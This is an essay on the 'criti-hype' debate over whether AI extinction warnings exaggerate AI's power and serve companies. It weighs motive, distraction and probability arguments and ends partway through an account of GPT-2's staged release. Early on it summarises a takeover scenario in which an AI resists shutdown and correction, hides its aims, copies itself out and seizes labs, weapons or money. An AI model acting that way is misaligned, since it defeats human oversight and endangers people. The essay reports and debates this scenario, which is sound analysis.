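# The "criti-hype" charge: do warnings of AI extinction inflate the technology?

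## What the criti-hype charge says and where it came from

Criti-hype is criticism of a technology that accepts its promoters' inflated claims and spreads them further. Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word in February 2021, with social media and other heavily promoted inventions in mind. Since 2023, critics have applied it to warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill all humans or permanently end human control of the future. They say these warnings overstate what AI can do, serve the companies that build it, and draw attention away from harm it already causes. The people who give the warnings include heads of AI companies, their employees, and academics who don't work for any AI company.

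The danger they describe is best known from the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A machine can become more capable without its goals coming to match its designers' goals, and training may give it a goal nobody intended. Almost any goal gives it a reason to prevent its shutdown, resist changes to the goal, gather skills and resources, and hide all this until it is strong enough to act. It might then copy itself onto outside computers and take control of laboratories, weapons or money, and people could no longer stop it. Richard Seymour, a critic of the warnings, summarises the argument along these lines in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), but denies that a language model has goals in the sense the argument depends on.

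### Social media and the first use of the word

Vinsel complained of writers who "invert boosters' messages". They keep the promoters' claims of extraordinary change but replace the benefits with dangers, as if covering start-ups' press releases with hellscapes. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* quotes Vinsel's definition of the word as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Vinsel meant journalists and also academics who, since at least the 1990s, had won grants to study the social and moral side of one "emerging technology" after another. In his view, many of these academics, though not all, had made the hype worse.

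The leading examples of criti-hype came from critics of social media. Shoshana Zuboff's book on "surveillance capitalism" describes platforms that use personal data to predict and modify behaviour. According to Umbau's *Don’t Believe the (Criti)-hype*, Vinsel cited Zuboff as an example of academic criti-hype because she often repeated marketing claims uncritically. In the Netflix documentary "The Social Dilemma", the campaigner Tristan Harris promoted the idea that designers' decisions would give two billion people thoughts they had not intended to have. Vinsel objected that Harris gave no evidence that designers can do this, as Nirit Weiss-Blatt recalls in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*.

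The writer Cory Doctorow applied the charge to Google and Facebook in April 2022, after Barack Obama had blamed "the algorithm" for radicalising people. *Don't believe Obama's Big Tech criti-hype*, published in Pluralistic, argues that critics who credit the platforms with mind control support the companies' sales claims. Google and Facebook charge advertisers a premium because they promise to change what people do, Doctorow wrote, but the evidence for that promise is thin. Procter & Gamble stopped spending $100 million a year on online advertising and saw no drop in sales. Facebook ran an experiment on 61 million users to see whether it could get them to vote, and about 280,000 of them, fewer than one in 200, voted when the experimenters had expected them to stay at home.

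Without the figures, this argument would show only that a critic's claim resembles a sales pitch, which proves little because some sales pitches are true.

Törnberg (2025) adds, in *Hype, financial narratives, and self-fulfilling prophecies in surveillance capitalism*, that when critics warn that platforms lock in users and steer their behaviour, investors hear a promise of monopoly profits. Their money then gives the platforms real power. Uber's $5 rides, for example, looked like proof of superior technology, but venture capital was paying for them. Törnberg ends with AI, where the companies themselves now warn that the technology could destroy or enslave humanity.

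### How the word moved to AI

Critics got their first large target in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology, asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause. It warned of both near dangers (propaganda and lost jobs) and distant ones (nonhuman minds that might replace us and the "loss of control of our civilization"). More than 27,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak.

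The essay in Umbau, a journal from an art and design school in Karlsruhe, used Vinsel's word for both the letter and the newspapers that repeated its claims. It also reported a reply from Emily Bender, a linguist, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist whom Google had forced out. The letter had cited a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of language models that the two wrote with others. They said they had meant the concentration of power in a few hands, systems that reproduce oppression, and environmental damage from heavy energy use, and never AI "becoming too powerful".

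Weiss-Blatt's April 2023 Techdirt article applied the advertising argument to AI almost word for word. The journalist Joseph Bernstein had observed that alarm about disinformation helps Facebook, since a machine that persuades anyone of anything is the best product an advertiser could ask for. Weiss-Blatt replaced the advertisers with future employees and investors, and the persuasion machine with one that might become superintelligent. The main example was Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who had described the bad outcome of AI as "lights out for all of us". The analogy is incomplete, because Doctorow could cite tests of whether advertising works, while nobody in 2023 could test what AI would be able to do ten years later. Weiss-Blatt's case rested largely on the complaint that the other side had no evidence either.

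The Center for AI Safety released the most quoted of the warnings, its *Statement on AI Risk*, on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center, a non-profit, wanted to make such worries easier to voice and to show how many experts shared them. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI, signed. So did the heads of three leading laboratories, Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and executives from Microsoft and Google. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on an effective altruism forum, noted that Meta was absent.

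Accounts of who signed the statement vary a good deal. The forum announcement describes a coalition of experts, professors and technology leaders. The headline of DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) put the executives first, and some critics later wrote of "hundreds of industry leaders". The mix matters because a signature from someone with a product to sell invites a suspicion that a professor's does not. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, tried to head off the complaint about distraction on the day the statement was released. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, he listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks, and asked governments and industry to confront extinction risk as well.

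Alex Hanna, research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Bender gave the fullest early statement of the charge in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list harms including wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, wage theft by management software, and the traumatic work of labelling toxic text. They say that corporate laboratories produce "pseudoscientific research reports" that point regulators at imaginary scenarios, and that "AI doomers" then cite those reports. They add that language models do not understand text and cannot reason. That last claim is about the abilities of 2023 systems, and the rest of the argument does not depend on it, because a wrongful arrest is just as bad if the software can reason. An editorial in Nature in June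 2023 similarly argued that talk of doomsday suited the technology companies and hindered regulation of the harm AI was already doing.

Most of this criticism appeared in magazines and newspapers. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found hardly any scholarly work that sets out the sceptics' position rigorously. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), an academic paper on regulating AI products that cannot do what their sellers promise, does use Vinsel's term. Its example is Senator Jeff Merkley's worry that emotion recognition would let governments identify dissidents with great accuracy. The paper argues that a law written with such an accurate product in mind would miss many of the ways the real, inaccurate technology is used in hiring and criminal investigations.

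### The charge in 2026

The argument resumed in 2026. In April the BBC published an article on why AI companies want people to be afraid of them. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports Bender's contribution, that the companies point to a future monster to distract from environmental destruction and labour exploitation. In September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning of extinction, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of extinction from AI in the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Seymour's essay appeared within days, as did *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* by the technology critic Paris Marx (2026), which argued that tales of rogue AI win press coverage and impress investors. By October the business magazine Fortune had published the same argument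 in Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026).

The meaning of "criti-hype" has changed. Vinsel was accusing outside critics of believing the promoters too readily, a charge of credulity that requires no view about motives. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, defines criti-hype as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech", and Seymour likewise applies it to an industry talking about its own product. In this sense, it is a charge of salesmanship against companies. A professor with nothing to sell can be credulous but can hardly be guilty of salesmanship, so a reply that clears someone of one charge doesn't answer the other.

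### Three claims in one

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, a defence of the warnings, Alexander (2026) sorts the accusations by supposed motive: to advertise the product, to distract from near-term harms, or to win rules that ban everyone except a few well-connected firms. Alexander thinks all the accusations are false. The sorting is useful, but it leaves out the separate question of whether the warnings are accurate. It is clearer to divide the charge as follows.

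- The exaggeration claim: the warnings overstate what AI can do, will do or is likely to cause.
- The interest claim: the warnings serve AI companies, through sales, investment or favourable rules. Regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it should control, belongs here.
- The distraction claim: the warnings take attention, money or law-making away from present harms, such as bias, fraud, surveillance and job loss.

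A warning can exaggerate the danger, serve AI companies or distract from present harms without doing the other two. If a researcher with no stake in any company sincerely puts the chance of extinction at 30 per cent when the real chance is negligible, and the forecast frightens investors off, the warning is exaggerated but doesn't help AI companies. A chief executive who accurately describes a real danger may impress buyers, much as a truthful account of a missile's range helps the firm that makes it. A correct warning from a disinterested speaker could still take up the only hearing a legislature had planned to hold on facial recognition, while an exaggerated one might interest legislators in AI generally and make them more willing to act on facial recognition too.

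Some critics separate their objections to hype from questions of accuracy or sincerity. Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, sets accuracy aside and objects to hype because it entrenches the industry's power. Seymour writes in *Jacobin* that he does not doubt the good faith of Coxon and Hubinger. Proof of their sincerity would answer an accusation of lying, which Seymour does not make, but not the accusation about money.

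The claims can still affect one another. If Törnberg is right that stories about platforms drew the capital that made parts of those stories come true, a warning that overstates AI's abilities when it appears could help fund the development of those abilities. The warning would later look like foresight, even though it was an exaggeration when made.

A warning can exaggerate in four ways. It can overstate what AI can do now, what it will be able to do, how likely a catastrophe is, or how soon it would come. Merkley's worry about emotion recognition concerned present ability, as did the pause letter's claim that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". The Umbau essay dismissed that claim on the ground that ChatGPT was only a text generator. Jones disputes a forecast of future ability when he says there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement, in which AI would build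 ever better AI. Hubinger's figure covers both likelihood and timing, and someone could accept the 10 per cent probability without accepting that the catastrophe would come within a decade.

Someone can be right on one of the four and badly wrong on another. For example, a system may turn out as capable as its makers predicted and never threaten anyone. The 2023 statement is hard to fault on most of the four because it gives no probability, date or description of any system. It commits its signatories only to the view that the risk is large enough to rank with pandemics and nuclear war. Hubinger's forecast is much easier to fault.

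### Who makes the charge, and what they want

Critics on the left are the most visible group, though the left is divided. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the left-wing magazine The Nation two days before the essays by Seymour and Marx, Futrelle (2026) told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. Hanna and Bender want policy based on research into existing harm. Green thinks better public understanding of AI will not be enough, and wants organised movements to undermine the legitimacy of people who hype AI and take some control of the technology's direction.

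Open-source developers, their investors and some politicians instead make the regulatory capture version of the charge, which Alexander calls the most popular. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. People in this group mostly want fewer rules for AI developers. Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt article includes a related objection from the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who complains that doomers favour precautionary rules and almost never discuss their drawbacks.

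Some AI researchers think the danger is imaginary. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2023 that AI doomism was "becoming indistinguishable from an apocalyptic religion". The Decoder noted that his name was missing from the May statement. LeCun was paid by an AI company, and if that is a reason to discount other people's warnings, it is also some reason to discount his reassurance.

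Journalists without an obvious camp make the distraction claim too. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, argues that people who blindly believe the warnings miss real risks, such as the upheaval as AI changes how people work and communicate. You can therefore infer little about a person's politics from their agreement with the charge, since Hanna and Bender want regulators to do more about the AI already in use, while Sacks wants them to leave AI companies largely alone.

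## The arguments for and against the charge

### From danger to power

The critics' main argument is that anyone who believes the warning has a reason to buy the product, or shares in the company that makes it. To kill everyone, a machine would have to make long plans, do original science, break into computers and talk people into helping it. A machine that could do all this could also write reports and answer customers. As Serazio puts it, "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails." Serazio also says the industry would need so large a claim because AI costs an enormous amount to build, the business model is still speculative, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were aiming for trillion-dollar stock market flotations. Investors will pay that much only for something they think is extraordinarily powerful.

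The inference is weaker than it looks, because AI could cause mass death in some ways without having general ability. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Torben Swoboda and six co-authors, describes an experiment in which researchers easily repurposed a drug-design system to design poisons. Though too specialized for ordinary office work, the system generated thousands of potential chemical weapons, some of them possibly deadlier than any known.

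The inference from danger to capability is stronger when the warning is about AI escaping human control, since a machine that outwits everyone would need broad competence. But such warnings are usually about future machines, not the ones customers can buy now. A warning that a product may deceive its owner also gives businesses a reason not to buy it. Extinction warnings present AI as both powerful and unreliable, and only experiments on readers can show which impression is stronger.

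According to Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, the companies also benefit because the more dangerous a technology seems, the more its makers look like the only people fit to manage it. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, traces this to a myth Silicon Valley has cultivated, of super-smart men whose inventions the rest of us can't comprehend. These men imply that AI is so dangerous because their special genius produced it, and Ball thinks they now seem to believe it. The danger can also create a market for protection. Besides OpenAI, Altman has a venture called Worldcoin, which offers an identity and financial system for the age of AI. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, remarks that the same entrepreneur supplies both the problem and the solution. Still, the public could just as well conclude that private companies shouldn't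 own anything so dangerous, as governments concluded about nuclear weapons.

Danger can also become a reason to invest. As Seymour puts it in Jacobin, "The risk is the justification". The argument is that somebody will build superintelligent AI and reckless people would build it badly, so careful people must build it first. Such fears helped justify founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought.

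The computer scientist Cal Newport found a newer instance in an essay excerpted in TagTeam's *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel*. Anthropic had published a report on AI that might design its own successor, and many readers took one section as a call for a worldwide pause. Newport points out that the report favours slowing down only "if it were possible", and suggests that Anthropic will have to keep going as long as the "least cautious" developers do. He calls the strategy "doom trolling".

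On these premises, worse news about the danger strengthens the case for spending more, so critics distrust the premises, though they may still be true. David Krueger, an AI researcher, gave a Canadian parliamentary committee a different explanation, published on openparliament.ca. He thinks the chief executives are desperate. In his view, they believe they are a few years away from building something that scares them, and they want someone to defuse the race but generally don't believe that anyone can. Executives would make much the same public statements whether Krueger or Newport is right, so testing the two accounts would require seeing whether the companies support rules that would slow them down along with their rivals.

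### Two meanings of "goal"

Seymour also objects to how the warnings use the word "goal". Engineers train a language model by reducing a measure of its errors, and they can call that reduction the model's goal. Researchers may also describe a finished model as if it had goals because the description predicts its behaviour well in tests, an approach philosophers call the intentional stance. In both uses, "goal" is shorthand for something that regularly happens. The extinction argument depends on "goal" meaning an inner cause that can produce further goals, such as avoiding shutdown. Seymour says the warnings switch to this meaning without any argument, and that a language model has no more inner goals than a thermostat does.

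LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, find the same slide across the field's vocabulary. They call it "glosslighting": using a technical term in a way that evokes its everyday meaning, while keeping the narrow definition to fall back on. "Alignment", for example, suggests moral harmony between machines and people, but usually refers to training on narrow stand-ins for human values, such as records of what people preferred. A well-known paper on "chain-of-thought" prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps, left open whether the model was really reasoning, yet its title says the method "elicits reasoning". The habit goes back at least to the name "artificial intelligence", which John McCarthy chose in 1955 partly to attract funding. In the 1970s Drew McDermott advised programmers to label a piece of code G0034 instead of UNDERSTAND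 and see if they could convince anyone that it understood something.

On this account, deception can occur without anyone intending it, as long as speakers can foresee how lay audiences will understand their words and institutions reward them for using those words. The same vocabulary then encourages both hopes and fears about superintelligence. LaCroix and colleagues add that the "end-goal" in either case is hype for the accumulation of capital. This claim is awkward because an effect that nobody has to intend is a goal only in the loose sense they criticize.

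The objection defeats any argument that derives self-preservation from the word "goal" alone, but it does much less against an argument from behaviour. A chess program beats people without any desire to win. Safety depends on how well a system can find a new route when someone blocks the old one, which a thermostat with a cut wire can't do at all. Seymour says that a language model doesn't actively persist over time. But LaCroix and colleagues describe an "agentic" system as a loop that generates text, calls other software, stores its intermediate results and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. They deny that this is agency in the ordinary sense, but it is a kind of persistence, and researchers can test what such loops do. Seymour grants that talk of goals predicts behaviour well within the range of tests so far, so the remaining disagreement is whether it would still do so outside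 that range, with more capable systems and higher stakes.

### Deep hype

Ordinary hype gathers around a product and often collapses when the product disappoints. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that the hype around artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do any intellectual task a human can, is "deep hype", which is much harder to discredit. Its promoters promise to transform civilisation at some unspecified time, so almost nothing that happens now can prove them wrong. People disagree about what AGI is, what it would be used for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed that AGI will exist when it has generated at least $100 billion in profits. Its effects on government, jobs, war, ethics and human survival are also uncertain.

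Extinction warnings fit into this scheme as "wishful worries", imagined threats that overshadow present problems. They create urgency and let industry leaders pose as "ethical guards" of the future. Unlike an ordinary sales promise, a threat of extinction can benefit the seller without ever coming true.

This explains how a warning could help the companies for many years without anyone checking it. But it is circular as evidence that the warnings exaggerate, because Belsunces Gonçalves assumes that AGI is a fiction and isn't technically feasible. The paper analyses statements by AI leaders but doesn't measure whether investors responded to the frightening statements, the hopeful ones or the products. Some of the forecasts it quotes can also be checked. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that there was a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028, and Dario Amodei said in 2024 that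 it could come as early as 2026, though also much later. If vagueness about the distant future makes a prediction suspect, confident predictions that nothing terrible will happen are suspect too.

### Motive, function and truth

The motive for a warning, its effect and its truth are separate matters, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about the others. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that people who wanted to slow AI down only sped it up by announcing that AGI was near. Serazio says that the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* compares modern technologists to Pangloss, the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists through every disaster that all is for the best. The article allows that their optimism, like Pangloss's, is sincere, but criticizes them for telling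 people to trust the process because "we are the responsible ones".

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim because of where it came from. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI, accuse critics of something close to it in "Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status", a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that even if chief executives are eager to exploit talk of danger, this has no bearing on how smart machines would behave. Finding out whether AI is dangerous requires studying AI rather than the companies' press releases.

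A speaker's financial interest doesn't determine whether AI is dangerous, but it can affect how much a listener should trust the warning. Suppose an electrician who makes a living by rewiring houses tells you that your wiring is dangerous. If you have only the electrician's word, the fee matters, because the electrician might say the same about sound wiring. If the electrician shows you a scorched cable, you can look at the cable and mostly forget about the fee. With AI, the equivalent of the cable is a published argument or an experiment that other people can repeat. A company still chooses which experiments to run and which results to publish, so its interest remains relevant to what you don't get to see.

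Discounting a speaker's warning also isn't enough to show that the opposite is true. An electrician who says every house is dangerous has told you nothing about yours, so you are left with whatever you had reason to believe before. Similarly, critics who show that a chief executive would have warned of extinction whether or not AI was dangerous have removed one piece of support for the warning, but they haven't given a reason to think AI is safe.

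It is also unclear whether warning of extinction serves an AI company's interest. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to consider the evidence against smoking, and decided to call for more research instead of fighting the findings directly. Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy executives have typically played risks down. By that standard, a company that says its own product might kill everyone is speaking against its interest, which makes the warning somewhat more credible. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, draws the opposite lesson from the tobacco meeting. In his view, AI companies have found a radically different defence against regulation by flooding the debate with possible future risks. The warning is less credible if a company would be likely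 to give it without believing it.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers make this clearer. Take 200 people who work in AI. Half sincerely believe it could cause extinction and half don't, so before anyone speaks the odds that a given person is sincere are even. Suppose 80 of the 100 believers warn the public. So do 40 of the 100 others, because a warning makes their work sound important or helps their employer. That gives 120 warnings, of which 80 are sincere. In the form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

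P(sincere, given a warning) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67

The warning has raised the probability of sincerity from 50 to 67 per cent. Now suppose that giving the warning costs the speaker a fortune, perhaps because it means resigning and losing valuable shares. Fewer believers will do it, say 30 of the 100, but hardly anyone else will, say three:

P(sincere, given a costly warning) = (0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.03) = 0.91

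The strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio between the two groups. Believers are twice as likely as the others to issue a warning but ten times as likely to give up the fortune, so giving it up is better evidence of sincerity than words alone. Staying in the job reveals little. With the same numbers, 70 believers and 97 others decline to give up the fortune, so a person who stays still has a 42 per cent chance of being sincere. Critics who ask why worried researchers don't quit are relying on weak evidence.

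Much of the dispute over motives is about the figure of 40, the number of non-believers assumed to give a warning. If Kayser-Bril is right that the warnings are good strategy, non-believers might give them as often as believers do, and a warning would leave the probability of sincerity at 50 per cent. If such warnings usually hurt the company, perhaps only ten of the 100 non-believers would give one, and the probability would rise to 89 per cent.

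All these percentages measure sincerity, and sincere people can be wrong. How much their sincerity tells us about the danger depends on how often people in their position would believe in it if it did not exist. That could happen quite often, because people who expect AI to become immensely powerful are more likely to choose a career in it, so a laboratory might be full of believers either way. Sincere warnings are also not independent evidence if the speakers got their view from the same place. Jacobin points out that the forums of effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) and of AI safety have discussed the probability of doom for years. Warnings from ten researchers whom Bostrom's book persuaded are closer to one argument repeated ten times. The same applies to sceptics who rely on the same few essays.

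### The distraction argument, premise by premise

The distraction claim usually appears as an assertion. Swoboda and colleagues turned it into an argument with premises that one can test. The first premise is that talk of extinction has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while they argue for self-regulation.
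- It leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks.
- It leads politicians to concentrate their legislative proposals on AI that may exist one day.

The second premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. Together, the two premises imply that talk of extinction does distract from that harm. The paper examines whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. It concludes that the argument is largely unsupported. One of the seven co-authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. That is a reason to check the paper's choice of evidence with some care, though any reader can assess its reasoning.

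Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the alarm, and the paper finds no evidence that the alarm brought in the money. It adds that some of the investment could pay for work on present harms. The point about ChatGPT is a good one, but it doesn't rule out a smaller contribution from the warnings, of the kind Marcus suspects, and nobody has shown that there was none.

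Executives are prominent in the policy debate, but academics, politicians, philanthropists and civil society groups also signed the 2023 statement. Swoboda and colleagues attribute the executives' prominence to power and money they already had. Other industries have dominated their own policy debates without any talk of extinction. The US Senate hearing of May 2023 only partly supports the critics. Altman warned the senators of the dangers of AGI, but Belsunces Gonçalves records that Gary Marcus also told them "we're not that close to artificial general intelligence".

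The paper is weakest on how companies frame the discussion, where it offers two pieces of evidence that they don't dwell on future risks. In February 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. In July 2024 news reports said that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the US financial regulator about agreements that allegedly kept staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. An apology for an embarrassing product is little guide to what a company tells legislators, and the complaint suggests that OpenAI wanted silence about harm of every kind. The evidence is also old, and Kayser-Bril's description of the industry fits 2026 better than it would have fitted 2024. Anthropic's report on AI that builds its successor is plainly about future risk, and even Alexander,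 who defends the warnings, says the companies' statements have become much more dire.

The paper's best evidence on legislation comes from California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems, but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. He feared that it would burden the state's AI companies, and said it overlooked smaller, specialised systems that could prove just as disruptive. President Biden's executive order on AI likewise covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. On the other side, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in *AI going rogue* that Ursula von der Leyen, as president of the European Commission, used the 2023 statement's phrase "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament. Such speeches don't make law, but they help to decide which laws people propose next.

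The second premise assumes that attention to one danger comes at the expense of others. Swoboda and colleagues doubt this, citing figures collected in 2023 which suggest that internet searches about AI ethics, and funding for organisations that work on it, held steady or grew while worry about extinction was rising. They concede that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, removing bias from training data might do nothing to keep a superintelligent system under control, so an engineer with time for only one task has to choose. Some kinds of attention are also scarcer than others. A parliamentary committee with one free afternoon has to choose what to discuss, while a philanthropist can increase a budget to fund work on both dangers.

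The distraction claim could be true even if all four alleged effects were imaginary. Extinction might crowd out other subjects because editors prefer it or because talented graduate students choose to work on it, and neither possibility is among the premises. The paper refutes one argument for the claim, but testing the claim itself requires counts and experiments.

### How likely a catastrophe has to be

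Even if the critics are right that the warnings exaggerate, it matters by how much. In *Big bang, low bar*, the Cambridge philosopher Price (2024) defends a rule from safety engineering that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. The essay was a reply to the 2023 Nature editorial, which had dismissed talk of AI doomsday as "fearmongering" and compared it to a magician's sleight of hand.

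Price uses air travel to illustrate how low the acceptable risk might be. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one for every 10 million flights. Price takes that rate as a crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from a technology that threatens the whole species. Hubinger's estimate of 10 per cent is a million times that limit. If Hubinger has exaggerated a hundredfold and the true figure is 0.1 per cent, the risk is still 10,000 times the limit. The comparison is loose, since one number is a risk per flight and the other a risk per decade. But it shows that the danger could deserve serious attention even if it has been greatly exaggerated. To justify ignoring it, critics would have to show that its probability is close to zero.

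A standard objection to this sort of reasoning, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities count whenever the stakes are high enough, anyone can demand anything by threatening a large enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. That is true of the published estimates, but many critics dispute those estimates. Price's rule describes how to act on a probability and can't be used to judge whether the people who supplied it overestimated it. He accepts that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people giving the warnings.

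Price also thinks attacks on the motives of people who give warnings are mostly noise. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals for its booster rockets, argued for hours on the eve of the launch in January 1986 that the seals could fail in the cold. A NASA manager asked if they wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while the NASA engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about one in 100.

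The Thiokol case is a good example of how people with a schedule to keep treat bad news. It fits AI less well, because Thiokol couldn't expect to sell more boosters by warning that they might explode, so no one had reason to suspect its engineers of salesmanship. Price himself makes an exception for attacks that bear on the credibility of the advice, and the claim about companies' interests falls under that exception when people rely on a company's word.

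Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2023 statement, published a long set of answers to objections on his website in July 2024. He rejects the comparison with Pascal for the same reason Price does. He answers the complaint about distraction much as Hendrycks did when the statement came out, by saying that societies need to deal with both present and catastrophic harms. Both answers are about what governments ought to do, while the distraction claim is about what happens in a busy legislature. Bengio also doubts that profit-seeking companies will make AI safe if left to themselves, so he shares much of the critics' distrust, but nothing he says rules out that the companies profit from warnings like his.

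### Plots, bootleggers and Baptists

Alexander answers the interest claim more bluntly, saying that a plot by companies to profit from fear of their own products would be "incredibly dumb". A government that believed the warnings might ban the product, and customers and recruits might stay away. Swoboda and colleagues also call the strategy risky, because it would probably bring more regulation now. Krueger went further in his testimony, calling the idea of a corporate publicity stunt "demonstrably false", although he allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype their products.

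The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff had offered an answer to this in 2023. In an essay quoted in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, he wrote that the companies are essentially saying "hold me back!" A man who shouts that in a bar looks fierce and runs little risk if he expects no fight. A company that expects no government to stop it can likewise ask for restraint with little risk. A warning might also hurt the industry as a whole but help the one company that customers come to see as the responsible choice. And the benefit can come long before the harm, if investors put in money this year and regulators act in five years. So Alexander's argument is strong against the claim that the whole industry agreed on a plan. It is weaker against the claim that one company is being opportunistic, and it doesn't address Seymour and Serazio's view that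 the warnings help to sell AI without anyone having planned it.

Economists have a model of how that can happen in politics. Bruce Yandle named it "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983, after laws in parts of the United States that banned shops from selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists publicly argued for the laws on religious grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because their legal competitors couldn't sell it that day. The two groups never had to meet, and a politician could do the bootleggers a favour while citing the Baptists' reasons.

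The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the "bootleggers and Baptists" model to AI in June 2023. His Baptists are people who sincerely fear disaster, and his bootleggers are chief executives who would gain if regulation shut out new competitors. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) similarly argues that fear of superintelligence is driving decisions that leave AI "less transparent and more consolidated". But the model applies just as well to Andreessen, who invests in technology companies and opposes most regulation of AI. People who sincerely care about open research supply the moral case for light regulation, and investors like him stand to profit from it.

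Bootleggers can profit from a law against drink even if drink is harmful and the Baptists who support the law are sincere. The model is more useful for predicting what kind of rule each group will want. Bootleggers favour a ban on Sunday sales, but a law that stopped people drinking would ruin them. A large AI company acting from the same interest should welcome licences and paperwork that small rivals can't afford, and resist limits on its own largest models or liability for the damage they do.

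## The record of capability claims

AI companies have been making alarming statements about their own models since at least 2019, so some of these statements can now be compared with what happened. The record is most useful for checking two of the four kinds of claim that a warning can exaggerate: what AI can do now and what it will be able to do by some date. It is much less useful for checking claims about how likely a catastrophe is or when one would come.

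### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and could continue an invented news story for several paragraphs. OpenAI published a much smaller version and withheld the full one "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse. None of these concerns was about extinction, but many newspapers reported that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release.

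*At the Frontier of Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt* (Kherroubi Garcia, 2026) treats the announcement as an early case of a marketing strategy. In the 1970s the computer engineer Gene Amdahl accused IBM's sales staff of spreading "fear, uncertainty, and doubt" about his company's machines. Kherroubi Garcia thinks AI companies now spread fear about their own products to win the public's trust.

OpenAI released the rest of GPT-2 in stages: the 355-million-parameter version in May 2019, the 774-million-parameter version in August, and the full model in November. In the meantime, outside researchers studied how it could be misused. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but in November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By then, withholding the full model was no longer effective, because two graduate students at Brown University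 had built and published their own version in August.

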